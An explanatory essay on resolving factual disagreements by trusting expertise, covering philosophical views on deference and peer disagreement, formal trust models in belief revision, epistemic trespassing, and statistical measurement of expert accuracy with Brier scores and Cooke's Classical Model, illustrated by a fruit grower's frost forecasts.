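# Settling disagreements by trust in domain expertise, and how that expertise is measured

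## What it means to settle a disagreement by trust

People who disagree about a matter of fact can argue further, gather more evidence, take a vote, or let whoever knows the subject best settle it. Patients do the last of these with doctors, and courts do it with expert witnesses. The parties can also be institutions or computer programs, and anyone or anything that gives an answer or a probability is usually called an "agent". Settling a disagreement by trust requires an estimate of how good each agent is at the kind of question in dispute, and a rule for using that estimate when the agents contradict each other.

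A fruit grower's trees are in blossom on an April afternoon. A frost overnight would kill the crop unless she runs heaters, which cost money. She asks two advisers whether the orchard will fall below freezing before dawn. One says yes, the other says no, and neither can prove it by evening.

The grower can suspend belief, but she cannot avoid the decision, because the heaters stay off while she is undecided. Bryan Frances and Jonathan Matheson make this point in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) with a doctor whose colleagues are split between surgery and medication. The doctor can decline to believe that either treatment is better, but if she goes on investigating for days, she has in effect chosen not to operate.

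### Precedence, weight and deference

Trust, in this setting, is the influence one gives an agent's answer because of the agent's estimated expertise. The word covers three different arrangements.

Under precedence, the grower ranks her advisers and follows the highest-ranked one whenever they conflict. Under weighting, every answer counts, but those of better advisers count more. With two advisers and a yes-or-no question, both methods lead to the same choice, which is probably why people confuse them. With three advisers, the choices can differ. Suppose the best adviser is right nine times in ten and predicts frost, while two others, each right eight times in ten, predict none. Under precedence, the grower expects frost. But if the three err independently and frost was as likely as not beforehand, the relative likelihoods are 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.036 for frost and 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064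 for no frost, so frost has a 36% chance. The two lesser advisers together outweigh the best one, and they also do so under the log-odds weights that statisticians derive from accuracy.

Deference concerns one's own judgement: one lets another agent's judgement guide one's belief or decision in place of one's own. The philosopher Adam Elga gave its extreme form a precise definition. To treat an adviser as an "expert", as Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, uses the word, is to satisfy

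P(H | the adviser has probability function P′) = P′(H)

for every claim H in the adviser's subject. If the forecaster's probability for rain is 60%, mine is 60% too. Someone who does this relies on the forecaster's information and also on the way she reasons from it, and these can come apart. Elga imagines a man who has secretly seeded the clouds. He should not adopt the forecaster's 5% for rain, since she lacks a fact that he has. He should adopt the probability she would have if she knew about the seeding, P′(H | X), where X is his extra information. Elga calls an adviser whom one follows in this way a "guru".

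He thinks that hardly anyone deserves either kind of deference. A forecaster who became confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow would no longer deserve to be followed, so nobody follows a forecaster no matter what she says. Philosophers have since proposed less demanding conditions than the first formula, including one called Total Trust. But most real cases call for partial deference, and how much to defer depends on the estimate of the adviser's quality.

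### What the estimate is an estimate of

The simplest measure of an agent's quality is accuracy, the probability that the agent answers a question correctly. Accuracy is always specific to a domain, the set of questions on which someone claims or measures the agent's expertise. If an adviser is 90% accurate about tomorrow's rainfall, we can't infer from this how accurate he is about apple prices.

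When there are several agents, a second property, conditional independence, matters as much. Two agents are conditionally independent if, once the true answer is fixed, knowing one agent's answer doesn't help predict the other's. The true answer has to be fixed because two good advisers will agree most of the time just by both being right, so their agreement doesn't show that they share a source. Dependence shows in their mistakes, since two advisers who read the same public forecast will be wrong on the same nights.

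Accuracy also differs from standing. Worsnip's *Deference to Experts* distinguishes a "status conception" of expertise, on which an expert is anyone the public treats as an authority, from a "reliability conception", which requires a record of being right. Status is easy to see, but people who have it may be biased, misinformed or dishonest. Reliable people merit deference almost by definition, but checking someone's record requires knowing the right answers independently, and a person who knows them has less need of the expert. As a compromise, Worsnip suggests treating people with the public status of experts as experts unless there are strong reasons to think them unreliable. For settling disagreements, reliability has to come first, because the calculations use how often an agent is right, and reputation is only evidence of that, sometimes poor evidence.

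### Peers, equal weight and the steadfast reply

Philosophers have mostly studied the special case in which the two sides are equally good judges, whom they call epistemic peers. Elga counts two people as peers about a claim if, should they disagree about it, they are equally likely to be mistaken. Others define peers as people who are equal in evidence, intelligence, care and freedom from bias.

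The choice of definition matters. In the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Frances and Matheson describe someone who is very confident that global warming is happening and who thinks Taylor is as likely as he is to judge the matter correctly. But he also thinks that if Taylor turned out to deny it, the chance that he is right and Taylor is wrong would be over 95%. He regards Taylor as his equal in general accuracy but as less likely to be right if they disagree. The grower needs the second kind of estimate because she already faces a disagreement.

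According to the equal weight view, one should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as one's own. The standard illustration comes from David Christensen. Two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Each should now be about as confident in the one figure as in the other. (Neither should settle on $44, which nobody calculated.)

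Elga's argument for the view uses a horse race. You and a friend, whom you think as good a judge as yourself, watch the finish from the same stand and name different winners. Suppose it were reasonable for you to be 70% confident that you were right. Then it would be reasonable to be that confident each time you disagreed over a long series of races, and you would end up nearly certain that you had the better record, even though you had only compared your verdicts with your friend's. Elga finds that absurd, and it stays absurd even if you are the better judge, because comparing verdicts gave you no evidence of it.

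Defenders of steadfast views reply that a person may sometimes keep their belief. Peter van Inwagen appeals to private insight that a person cannot pass on to the other side. The usual answer is that the other side may have such insight too. Thomas Kelly argued in 2005 that whoever has in fact read the shared evidence correctly may keep their belief, while the other person should revise theirs. This may be true of what the evidence supports, but it doesn't help the grower decide what to do, because she cannot tell which adviser has read the evidence correctly.

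A later case of Kelly's is harder to dismiss. Two peers misread evidence that supports a hypothesis to degree 0.3. They arrive at 0.7 and 0.9, then meet and settle on 0.8. It seems odd to call that result reasonable. Some defenders of equal weight answer that the peers responded rationally to learning each other's opinion, and that the flaw in the final belief comes from the original misreading. I think they are right about the peers, but their answer also implies that averaging opinions, however they are weighted, does not remove a mistake that all the agents have made.

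The debate over conciliatory views, which include equal weight, is still open. One critic published an "obituary" for them in 2014, and another declared in 2024 that there was "no hope" for them. Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, defends them as a live working hypothesis. He leaves open whether evidence about a person's own reliability should change their beliefs about the subject itself, but argues that if it should, something like equal weight probably follows.

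Much of this quarrel depends on one of the disputants being oneself. David Enoch argues that people cannot help reasoning from their own beliefs, and so may count a disagreement more against the other party than against themselves. That argument gives no reason to favor one of two outside advisers. The grower can treat her advisers as two thermometers of known quality that give different readings. Whether she may treat her own opinion as a third thermometer is a further question, and Roger White's *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2012) explores the difficulties.

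### Elga's rule

Elga's general rule covers unequal parties as well as equals, which matters because exact peers are rare. Under this rule, when you learn that an adviser disagrees with you, your confidence in your own answer should equal your prior estimate of the chance that you would be the one who was right, given a disagreement in the circumstances you now know about.

"Prior" means setting aside your own reasoning on the disputed question and what you know of the adviser's answer. Otherwise, you could always reason that the answer is yes, the adviser said no, and the adviser is therefore unreliable. "Prior" does not have to mean earlier in time.

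How much you should trust your friend's answer over your own depends on the circumstances of the disagreement. If you thought beforehand that she would be the mistaken one in 80% of your disagreements during very hot weather, then when you disagree in the heat you should be 80% confident that the mistake is hers, however good she is in general. The same reasoning applies to absurd answers. Suppose you calculate each share of the dinner bill as $28 and your friend gets $280. You find her figure insane, and before doing the sum you would have expected to be right in most disagreements of that sort, so you should favor your own figure. But if she finds your figure equally insane, and each of you has been right in half of your past disagreements of this kind, you are back to even odds.

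The rule also lets people discount those who disagree with them on related questions. Elga describes Ann and Beth, friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about abortion. Ann already thinks Beth is wrong about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Even setting aside her own reasoning about abortion, she does not expect Beth to be right about it, so the rule lets her discount Beth's view. Elga welcomes this, because otherwise the equal weight view would force people to suspend judgement on nearly everything controversial. But it also means that when a question is tied to many others, people will mostly trust those who already agree with them, and their ratings of one another will partly reflect the original dispute. Trust settles a disagreement best when someone can rate the parties without first taking a side.

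Elga writes that he has "no substantive answer to offer" to the separate question of how to arrive at the ratings. He regards it as a huge question that differs from one domain to the next.

### The rule with numbers

Suppose now that the grower has only one adviser and forms her own view as well. She is right about frost 80% of the time and the adviser 90% of the time, independently. Over a thousand evenings they will both be right on 720 and both wrong on 20. On the other 260 they disagree; she is right on 80 of those and the adviser on 180. So

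P(she is right | they disagree) = 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18) ≈ 0.31.

The adviser is right 90% of the time overall, but only 69% of the time on evenings when she disagrees. When the two agree, they are right 97% of the time (720 evenings out of 740). If she follows the adviser every night, she will be right 90% of the time, and with these figures she could not do better by using her own opinion. But she can still use her opinion to judge how confident to be, which affects whether she should run the heaters. Suppose she expects frost and the adviser does not. The chance of frost is still 31%, so if losing the crop would cost more than about three and a quarter times as much as running the heaters, she should run them, even though the adviser is the better judge and expects no frost. She could not work this out from a rule of precedence that gave her only the winning answer.

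The same arithmetic shows how dissent from a less reliable agent affects the adviser's chance of being right. If the dissenter is right 80% of the time, the adviser's chance falls from 90% to 69%. If the dissenter is guessing and is right half the time, it stays at 90%. If the dissenter is right only 40% of the time, it rises to 93%. Elga also notes that disagreement from someone who is wrong often enough should make one more confident.

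The example either assumes that frost and no frost are equally likely before anyone speaks or ignores who gave which answer. If frost comes on one night in ten, and both parties are as accurate on frosty nights as on mild ones, then when the grower predicts no frost and her adviser predicts frost, she is right 80% of the time, although he is the better judge. When their predictions are reversed, she is right only about 5% of the time. Elga's rule can account for this because the circumstances it covers include who gave which answer, which a simple comparison of 80% with 90% leaves out.

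It also assumes that their errors are independent. Even if their accuracies stay the same, her chance of being right when they disagree can be anywhere from zero to one third, depending on how often they are wrong on the same nights. If the adviser errs only on nights when she does too, she is wrong whenever they disagree, and when they agree they are right 89% of the time instead of 97%.

The example assumes the two accuracies. In practice, someone has to decide which questions they cover, since an adviser's record on open fields may not hold in a frost hollow. That person then has to measure the accuracies from past questions with known answers if there are any, and otherwise from patterns of agreement or outward signs such as credentials. Only then can the grower choose between precedence and weights, check whether her advisers tend to be wrong on the same questions, decide how far to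 defer, and find out over later seasons whether the weighting did better than counting everyone equally.

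## Marking out the domain in which an agent is trusted

People who know the weather can judge whether an orchard will freeze overnight, but whether a city should close its schools during an epidemic isn't a question for any one profession. If an epidemiologist tells the city council to close the schools for a month and an economist tells it to keep them open, the council has to work out what they disagree about before it asks which of them is the better expert.

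Say the epidemiologist estimates that closing the schools would prevent 40 deaths, and the economist estimates that it would cost $200 million in lost work and the pupils' later earnings. If they accept each other's figures, they disagree only about whether preventing a death is worth $5 million, and their records in epidemiology and economics cannot show who is right. A council willing to pay $10 million per death prevented would close the schools and one willing to pay $2 million would not, and neither would have made a factual mistake.

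Attitudes to risk raise the same difficulty. The figure of 40 deaths might be the average of a 90% chance that closing prevents 10 deaths and a 10% chance that it prevents 310 because the hospitals would otherwise have overflowed. An epidemiologist can estimate those chances, but the public or its representatives should judge how much to give up for protection against the rare disaster. A survey researcher may be an expert on what residents would accept, but that doesn't settle what the council ought to do, especially if closing harms children and mostly benefits the old. Some philosophers believe that moral experts exist, but scoring them would require moral questions with agreed answers.

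Advisers often mix claims from inside and outside their expertise in a single statement. In *A Logic of Expertise*, Singleton (2021) imagines an economist who says that widespread vaccination against COVID-19 will help the economy recover and that the vaccine can cause health problems. In the example, the first claim is true, the second is false, and the economist is an expert only on the economy. Singleton calls such a statement "sound" because, although false as a whole, it is true without the part outside the speaker's expertise. A council would lose a correct forecast if it rejected the whole statement and would be wrong about the vaccine if it accepted all of it.

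### Trust as the ability to tell states apart

Booth and Hunter (2018), in *Trust as a Precursor to Belief Revision*, turn this striking-out into a procedure. In their example, a patient with breathing trouble goes to a doctor while wearing a necklace. The doctor tells her that she has a viral infection in her throat and mentions in passing that the jewel is not a diamond. The world has four possible states, since she is either sick or well and the jewel is either real or fake.

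For each adviser, the patient sorts these states into groups, or "cells". Two states go into the same cell if she does not trust that adviser to tell them apart. For the doctor, one cell holds the two states in which she is sick, and the other holds the two in which she is well. For a jeweller, the two states with a real diamond form one cell and the two with a fake form the other. Booth and Hunter call this sorting a partition.

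The doctor's report fits only one state, "sick, fake". The patient adds every other state in the same cell, in this case "sick, real", so she learns only that she is sick. She then picks whichever of these states she found most plausible beforehand. She had thought that she was well and that the diamond was real, so "sick, real" departs less from her old beliefs than "sick, fake" does. She ends up believing that she is sick and that the diamond is real. If the doctor had commented only on the diamond, the enlarged report would have included all four states, and she would have kept her old beliefs.

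In symbols, if Π(s) is the cell that contains state s, the patient replaces a report φ with

Π[φ] = the union of the cells Π(s) for every state s in which φ is true.

The last step, choosing the most plausible remaining states, comes from AGM, the standard logical theory of belief change, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. In AGM, a person always accepts new information and gives up as little as possible to make room for it. Booth and Hunter add an earlier step that filters the information through the adviser's partition. The patient ignores everything an adviser tells her if his partition has only one cell, and believes all of it if every state has its own cell.

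A list of trusted topics is enough for the doctor and the jeweller but fails in other cases. Hunter (2014) points out in *Belief Revision and Trust* that a doctor may know about lung infections in factory workers but not in people who work on a space shuttle. An adviser may also know that at least one of two things is true without knowing which.

Booth and Hunter illustrate this with a lamp that takes two batteries. It is bright if both work, dim if one does and dark if neither does. You supply one battery, which you believe is good, and an adversary supplies the other and tests the lamp in private. If he tells you that his battery is dead, you can believe him. If he tells you that it works, you shouldn't, because he may have seen a dim light and assumed that the dead battery was yours. But if he tells you that both batteries work, you will believe him, since you trust him to recognise a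 bright light. He can therefore convince you that his battery works by falsely claiming that both do. Partitions thus protect the listener from an adviser's ignorance but not from his dishonesty. Booth and Hunter find this vulnerability "neither surprising nor undesirable", because trusting someone to draw a distinction means accepting what follows from it.

Sometimes splitting the question further removes the difficulty. In *Joint Trust for Belief Revision*, Hunter and Booth (2023) describe two zoo workers who watch a sick animal on successive days. The second can report that it has eaten, but not that it hasn't, because it may have eaten the day before. Together they can report that it hasn't. The paper's formal definition doesn't give this result, because under it a group has authority only over claims on which some member already has it. Hunter and Booth acknowledge that the definition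 misses some intuitions about groups. But if one divides "it has not eaten" into a claim about each day, each worker is the authority on one claim. Ordinary partitions then give the right answer, since both reports are true only if the animal ate on neither day.

When two advisers contradict each other on a distinction that the patient trusts both of them to draw, no state is compatible with both reports. Hunter solves this by grading the trust. In his example, a general practitioner gets a 2 for recognising ear infections and a 1 for skin cancer, while a specialist gets a 2 for both. If the reports conflict, the patient raises the level of trust she requires until at least one state is compatible with the opinions that remain. When the advisers disagree about skin cancer, the practitioner's opinion drops out first and she believes the specialist. When they disagree about the ear infection,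 both opinions drop out together and she keeps her earlier view. Because the requirement rises for every report at once, she would also lose the specialist's undisputed opinion about her skin, which seems excessive when the disagreement is only about her ear.

### Inferring the facts and the expertise together

In these models, the patient already knows whom she trusts about what. A partition records what she thinks the doctor is expert in, and she may be wrong. Singleton and Booth (2022), in *Who's the Expert?*, instead treat each source's expertise as unknown and infer it from the same reports they use to infer the facts.

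In their hospital example, a reliable blood test shows that patient 1 has condition X. Dr A says that patient 2 has it too, and Dr B says that patient 2 does not. Each doctor either can or cannot recognise X, and patient 2 either has it or doesn't, which makes eight combinations. Singleton and Booth assume that sources are honest and that a source with expertise on a claim is always right about it. So Dr A can be an expert on X only if patient 2 has it, and Dr B only if patient 2 does not. That leaves four combinations:

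| Dr A can recognise X | Dr B can recognise X | Patient 2 has X |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No |
| No | No | Yes |
| No | No | No |

At this stage nothing favours either doctor. Then everyone learns that Dr A had earlier said patient 1 did not have X. The blood test contradicts him, which rules out the first row and shows that he is not an expert on X. But nobody yet knows whether patient 2 has X, because Dr B may not be an expert either.

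To get further, Singleton and Booth consider an "optimistic" rule, which credits the sources with as much expertise as the reports permit. It selects the second row, so one believes Dr B and concludes that patient 2 does not have X. The other doctor's mistake about one patient has therefore changed the diagnosis of another. This step is weaker than it may look, because the rule favours Dr B over a rival who made a mistake, although Dr B's own reports about X have never been tested.

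The assumptions exclude a lot:

- Nobody lies.
- Experts never make mistakes, so a forecaster who is right on 90% of nights would lose his standing at the first missed frost and rank with someone who tosses a coin.
- Expertise stays the same from case to case, so no doctor learns or goes out of date.
- At least one source is perfectly reliable, which real blood tests are not.
- Expertise on a claim is also expertise on its denial, so the model cannot describe a zoo worker whom one should believe only when he says that the animal ate.

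Singleton and Booth leave degrees of expertise to future work. The statistical methods that estimate accuracy from agreement allow for them.

Whom we believe can depend a lot on what we assume about the sources. One of Singleton and Booth's rules treats each report as a sign that the speaker knows about its subject. Suppose one source says that patient 3 has a fever, a second denies it, and the first adds that patient 4 also has a fever. Under this rule, we believe the first source about both patients, although nobody has checked anything and he has only said more. Singleton and Booth justify the rule by saying that sources tend to report only on matters where they have expertise, but many experts also report on other matters.

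### Experts outside their field

Linus Pauling won a Nobel Prize for chemistry and another for his campaign against atomic weapons. Later he claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. When medical researchers tested the treatments and did not find these effects, Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2019) uses him as an example of an expert who passes judgement in a field where he lacks competence.

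Ballantyne defines a field as a set of questions, and an expert in it as someone with enough of the relevant evidence and enough skill to interpret it well. Pauling had great skill in chemistry, but the evidence on whether vitamin C cures colds comes from clinical trials. Ballantyne objects to experts holding confident opinions in other fields, but not to their looking into those fields.

An outsider may find this kind of trespassing hard to spot because the person is an expert in another field. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022) applies the idea to the courts and argues that judges, lawyers and jurors can often recognise trespassing from a witness's credentials and track record. It also argues that a witness does not avoid trespassing just by admitting that they are not speaking as an expert on some point.

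The idea is harder to apply to what Ballantyne calls "hybridized" questions, which take evidence or skills from two or more fields to answer. His example is what caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous period, which paleontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study. Most people who answer such a question lack some of the necessary expertise, so he thinks trespassing is common and researchers should be less confident than they are. Researchers can learn what they lack, as the philosopher Alfred Mele did when he learned enough neuroscience to assess claims that free will is an illusion. They can also ask a colleague from the other field to check an answer, which Ballantyne compares to getting a right of way across someone's land.

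Watson (2022), in *Epistemic neighbors*, replies that Ballantyne draws the boundaries too sharply, and that much of what he counts as trespassing isn't trespassing. A family doctor who tells patients that there is no evidence that vaccines cause autism is not an expert in virology or epidemiology, but few people are better placed to tell them. Similarly, the haematologist in charge of a patient can overrule an oncologist who recommends a bone marrow transplant, without claiming to know more about cancer, if the patient cannot get the nutrition that a transplant requires.

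Watson's examples are convincing, but they don't show that expertise carries over from one field to another. The haematologist is judging a condition for the transplant that falls within his competence. The family doctor is passing on what epidemiologists found, and he is reliable because they are. If ten family doctors say the same thing, they add little to the original studies. Someone settling a disagreement can ask which part of the claim the expert's evidence covers, and leave aside whether the expert has broken a rule by speaking.

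Some questions are hard to divide among specialists. The number of infections a school closure prevents depends on whether the children meet elsewhere and whether their parents stay at home, so an epidemiologist's estimate already includes a forecast of how people will behave. When the parts of a question depend on each other this closely, it may be better to score people or teams on the whole question than to combine answers from separate specialists.

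### How wide to draw the domain

Ballantyne allows a field to be an extremely narrow set of questions. A narrow domain fits the question in dispute more closely, but it leaves fewer past answers to judge anyone by. Suppose the grower's orchard lies in a frost hollow, and she has a record of 40 frost forecasts by one adviser, eight for each of five kinds of site. He was right 30 times, or 75%.

| Kind of site | Right out of 8 | Raw score | Adjusted score |
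|---|---|---|---|
| Open field | 8 | 100% | 85% |
| Hillside | 7 | 88% | 80% |
| Lakeshore | 6 | 75% | 75% |
| Edge of town | 5 | 63% | 70% |
| Frost hollow | 4 | 50% | 65% |

His raw scores are perfect in open fields and no better than a coin toss in hollows, but eight forecasts for each kind of site are very few. An adviser with a 75% chance of being right on every forecast would still get a perfect score on at least one of the five kinds of site about 41% of the time. The overall score is less affected by chance, but if she uses it for the hollow, she ignores any real difference between sites.

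She can do better by pulling each score part of the way toward 75%. How far depends on how much of the spread is luck. With eight forecasts per site, luck alone would give the scores a variance of about 0.75 × 0.25 / 8 = 0.023. The actual variance of the five scores is 0.039. The remaining 0.016, about 40% of the total, is an estimate of the real differences between sites. So she keeps 40% of each score's distance from 75%, and the hollow's score goes from 50% to 65%. She would get the same result by adding twelve imaginary forecasts to each site, nine of them right:

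adjusted score = (number right + 9) / (8 + 12).

If the real differences are as large as estimated, the raw scores will typically miss the adviser's true accuracy at a site by about 15 percentage points, the overall score by about 13, and the adjusted scores by about 11. The pull also weakens as evidence builds up. With 80 forecasts for the hollow instead of eight, she would keep 87% of the distance instead of 40%.

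The adjustment can narrow the gap between two advisers. Suppose a second adviser was right on 28 of his 40 forecasts, including six of the eight for hollows. Moving his 75% for hollows toward his overall average of 70% by the same proportion gives 72%, against 65% for the first adviser. She should prefer the second adviser for her orchard even though his overall record is worse, but his lead for hollows has shrunk from 25 points to 7, and another few seasons could easily reverse it.

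Five sites give only a rough idea of how much accuracy really varies, so the 40% is uncertain. The method also treats the hollow like any other site. If she knows that his forecasting method doesn't account for how cold air collects in hollows, she has reason to pull his score less, or to pull it toward his record in other low-lying places. She should choose the categories before she looks at the scores, because almost any record of 40 forecasts contains a group of eight on which the adviser looks very accurate.

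## Measuring expertise on questions with known answers

The grower could work out that her first adviser was right about frost 75% of the time because she had his written forecasts and a thermometer in the orchard. To measure expertise this way, an assessor picks questions whose answers she knows or will soon learn. Statisticians call these seed questions. She collects the agents' answers before they can find out the truth, scores them by a rule she chose beforehand, and works out how much of the score could be luck.

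If an adviser gets a share *a* of *n* questions right, the standard error of that share is √(a(1 − a)/n). For an adviser with 30 right out of 40, it is 6.8 percentage points, and the usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from 62% to 88%. A second adviser with 28 right out of 40 is five points behind, but the standard error of the gap is ten points, so the records don't show which of them is better overall. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting a standard error with every language model test score, which developers seldom did at the time.

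### Choosing the seed questions

Good seeds resemble the question in dispute, and the agents must not know the answers. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, rank seeds by their subject and by whether the answer exists yet:

| | Nobody knows the answer yet | The answer exists, but the experts don't know it |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject as the question of interest | Most desirable | Reasonably desirable |
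| Neighbouring subject | Reasonably desirable | Last resort |

If health officials want to know what share of European children will be unvaccinated in 2030, they can ask experts in November about the share in recent years, provided the World Health Organization will publish that figure in December. Confidential reports on past salmonella outbreaks in Dutch provinces can supply seed questions for a study of the same provinces, but for a study of the whole European Union, those questions come from a neighbouring subject. When a parasite turned up in a new species of oyster, analysts had no data on that combination, so they asked about the same parasite in another oyster species and a related parasite in the newly affected species.

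Experts' scores on neighbouring questions are an uncertain guide to their performance on the questions of interest. Cooke, Mendel and Thijs found in 1988 that experts' performance on general almanac questions did not predict their performance in their own field. Experienced people did much better than inexperienced people on questions within the field, but about equally well on questions outside it. The form of the question can also matter. Hanea and Nane cite studies in which experts who were good at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on one another. They therefore want seed questions to have exactly the same format as the questions of interest and to require judgement, not just memory.

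Hemming, Hanea and Burgman (2021) acknowledge in *What is a Good Calibration Question?* that relevant seed questions with reliable answers are hard to find. An analyst usually needs people from the field to help write the questions, and those people cannot then take the test.

### Scoring probabilities

A count of right answers doesn't measure how confident the agent was. Suppose two new advisers give the grower a probability of frost for each of five nights.

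| Night | Frost? | First adviser | Squared error | Second adviser | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | No | 30% | 0.09 | 0% | 0 |
| 3 | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 100% | 0 |
| 4 | No | 20% | 0.04 | 0% | 0 |
| 5 | Yes | 40% | 0.36 | 0% | 1 |
| Average | | | 0.124 | | 0.200 |

Both advisers were on the right side of 50% on four nights out of five. The averages in the bottom row are their Brier scores, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with frost counted as 1 and no frost as 0. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. The second adviser did worse because he was certain on the night he was wrong.

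Squaring the errors has a purpose. If an adviser believes the chance of frost is *q* but states *p*, he should expect a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term on the right depends on what he says, and it is smallest when p = q, so he does best by stating what he believes. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "strictly proper". The unsquared difference between probability and outcome is not strictly proper. Under that rule, an adviser who believed that frost was 70% likely would do best by saying 100%. In the table, the unsquared differences average 0.32 for the first adviser and 0.20 for the second, so the ranking would reverse and the grower would be rewarding exaggeration.

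A proper score still combines two qualities, which are calibration, meaning that stated probabilities match how often the events happen, and the ability to separate events that happen from those that don't. In *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, Cooke (2013) imagines two experts who each forecast rain on 1,000 days. Each says 5% on a hundred days, 15% on another hundred, and so on up to 95%. For the first expert, it rains on exactly the stated share of days in every group. For the second, it never rains on the days below 50% and always rains on the days above. The first expert is perfectly calibrated and the second is poorly calibrated, but the second has the better Brier score, about 0.08 against 0.17, because the second expert's forecasts separate the wet days from the dry ones perfectly.

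Whether that ranking is a mistake depends on how people use the forecasts. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella should prefer the second expert, and could soon learn to treat anything above 50% as certain rain. An engineer who puts the second expert's 35% directly into a risk calculation would be using a figure that should be zero. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, designed his method for users like the engineer.

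### Cooke's Classical Model

Cooke published the Classical Model in 1991, and analysts have since used it on volcanoes, melting ice sheets and food-borne disease. It deals with quantities instead of yes-or-no questions. For each quantity, the expert states his 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, which are the values he thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of lying below. For tonight's low temperature, an adviser might give −4 °C, −1 °C and 3 °C. TU Delft's *How does the questionnaire for an structure expert judgment elicitation look like?* suggests next Saturday's maximum as a seed for a study of air temperature.

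The three values divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, the truth should land in them with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). After *N* seed questions, the analyst counts the share *s* that actually landed in each bin and calculates the relative information

I(s; p) = Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ),

which is zero if the shares match perfectly and grows as they move apart. An empty bin adds nothing to the sum. She multiplies the result by 2N and compares it with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. (There are three because once one knows three of the shares, the fourth follows.) This distribution gives approximately how often a well-calibrated expert would, by luck alone, get a result at least that bad. That probability is the expert's calibration score.

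Here are two experts on ten seeds:

| | Expected count | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% value | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Between the 5% and 50% values | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Between the 50% and 95% values | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Above the 95% value | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| 2N × relative information | | 0.89 | 15.0 |
| Calibration score | | 0.83 | 0.0018 |

For the second expert, the sum is 0.6 ln(0.3/0.05) + 0.4 ln(0.2/0.45) = 0.751, and twenty times that is 15.0. Hanea and Nane describe the score for these bin shares as "of order 10^-2", but their formula gives 0.0018. The first expert's 0.83 is the best possible score on ten questions, because a bin can't contain half an answer.

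The first score is about 460 times the second, although the two experts differ on only four questions. On those four, the true value fell outside the second expert's range, which should have contained it nine times in ten. A well-calibrated expert would miss two or more out of ten, as the first expert did, about 26% of the time, but would miss six or more, as the second did, only about once in 6,800 tests. The probability also falls roughly exponentially as the statistic grows. If both experts answered twenty questions with the same proportions of hits and misses, their scores would be 0.62 and 0.0000014, a ratio of about 450,000, although neither would be any better or worse calibrated.

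The calibration score therefore measures how strong the evidence against an expert is, and the second expert isn't 460 times worse. Small differences between high scores also don't mean much. Hanea and Nane compare the first expert with a colleague who gave the same ranges but whose 50% values were exactly right on four questions. An exact hit counts in the lower of the two middle bins, so the colleague's counts were 1, 6, 2 and 1, and his score was lower, at 0.39. Hanea and Nane suggest treating any score above about 0.05 as good.

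Scores fall as questions are added, so an analyst who compares experts from different studies has to allow for the number of seed questions each expert answered. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, does this by using the smaller number of questions in the formula for both experts, without changing the share of answers in each expert's bins.

### Information, the cutoff and the weight

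An expert can be well calibrated and still give ranges too wide to be useful. The model's second score, the information score, measures how concentrated the expert's answers are. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest range that contains every expert's values and the true answer, and extends it by 10% at both ends. She spreads the expert's probability evenly within each bin and compares the result with a flat distribution over the whole range. If the expert gives bin *k* probability pₖ and the bin covers a fraction rₖ of the range, the score for the question is Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ). She averages this over the questions. For quantities that span several powers of ten, she uses a logarithmic scale.

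On a question with a range from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 gets an information score of 0.55, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 gets about 1.15. Concentrating probability anywhere in the range raises the score. Answers of 15, 17 and 75 also get about 1.15, because they put almost half the probability between 15 and 17. The true answer affects the score only by helping to set the range, so experts can get high scores simply by being overconfident.

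An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff. Suppose the first expert in the table had an information score of 0.55 and the second had 1.15. Their products are 0.456 and 0.0021. If both experts meet the cutoff, the second gets less than half a percent of the total weight, although his information score is about twice as high. With a cutoff of 0.05, his weight is zero. Cooke intended calibration to dominate, and information mostly affects the relative weights of experts who are about equally well calibrated.

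The analyst uses these weights to average the experts' probability distributions into the forecast of a "virtual expert". To set the cutoff, she tries each expert's calibration score as the cutoff, scores the resulting virtual expert on the same seeds, and keeps the one that scores best. The weights need a cutoff to be strictly proper in the long run, meaning that over many questions experts gain most by stating their real beliefs. A variant of the model recalculates the information score for each question, so an expert who gives wide ranges on an unfamiliar topic loses influence there. Because the analyst chose the weights to do well on the seeds, their performance there doesn't establish whether they beat equal weighting on new questions.

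Most experts do badly on the calibration test. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, recalculated the scores of 453 experts from 45 published studies and found that 75% scored below 0.05. The studies used 7 to 21 seed questions each, with a median of ten.

Some of those experts may have scored poorly because their questions were related. In one study of political violence, eight of the 21 seeds were the numbers of terrorist attacks in eight parts of the world in 2016. If terrorism surged everywhere that year, an expert could miss all eight for the same reason, but the chi-squared comparison treats them as eight separate mistakes. Calleo estimates that the 18 to 21 seeds in three such studies carried only as much information as about 11 to 13 independent ones. In the worked example, if ten seeds carried only as much information as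 five, the second expert's score would rise from 0.002 to 0.057, just above the usual threshold.

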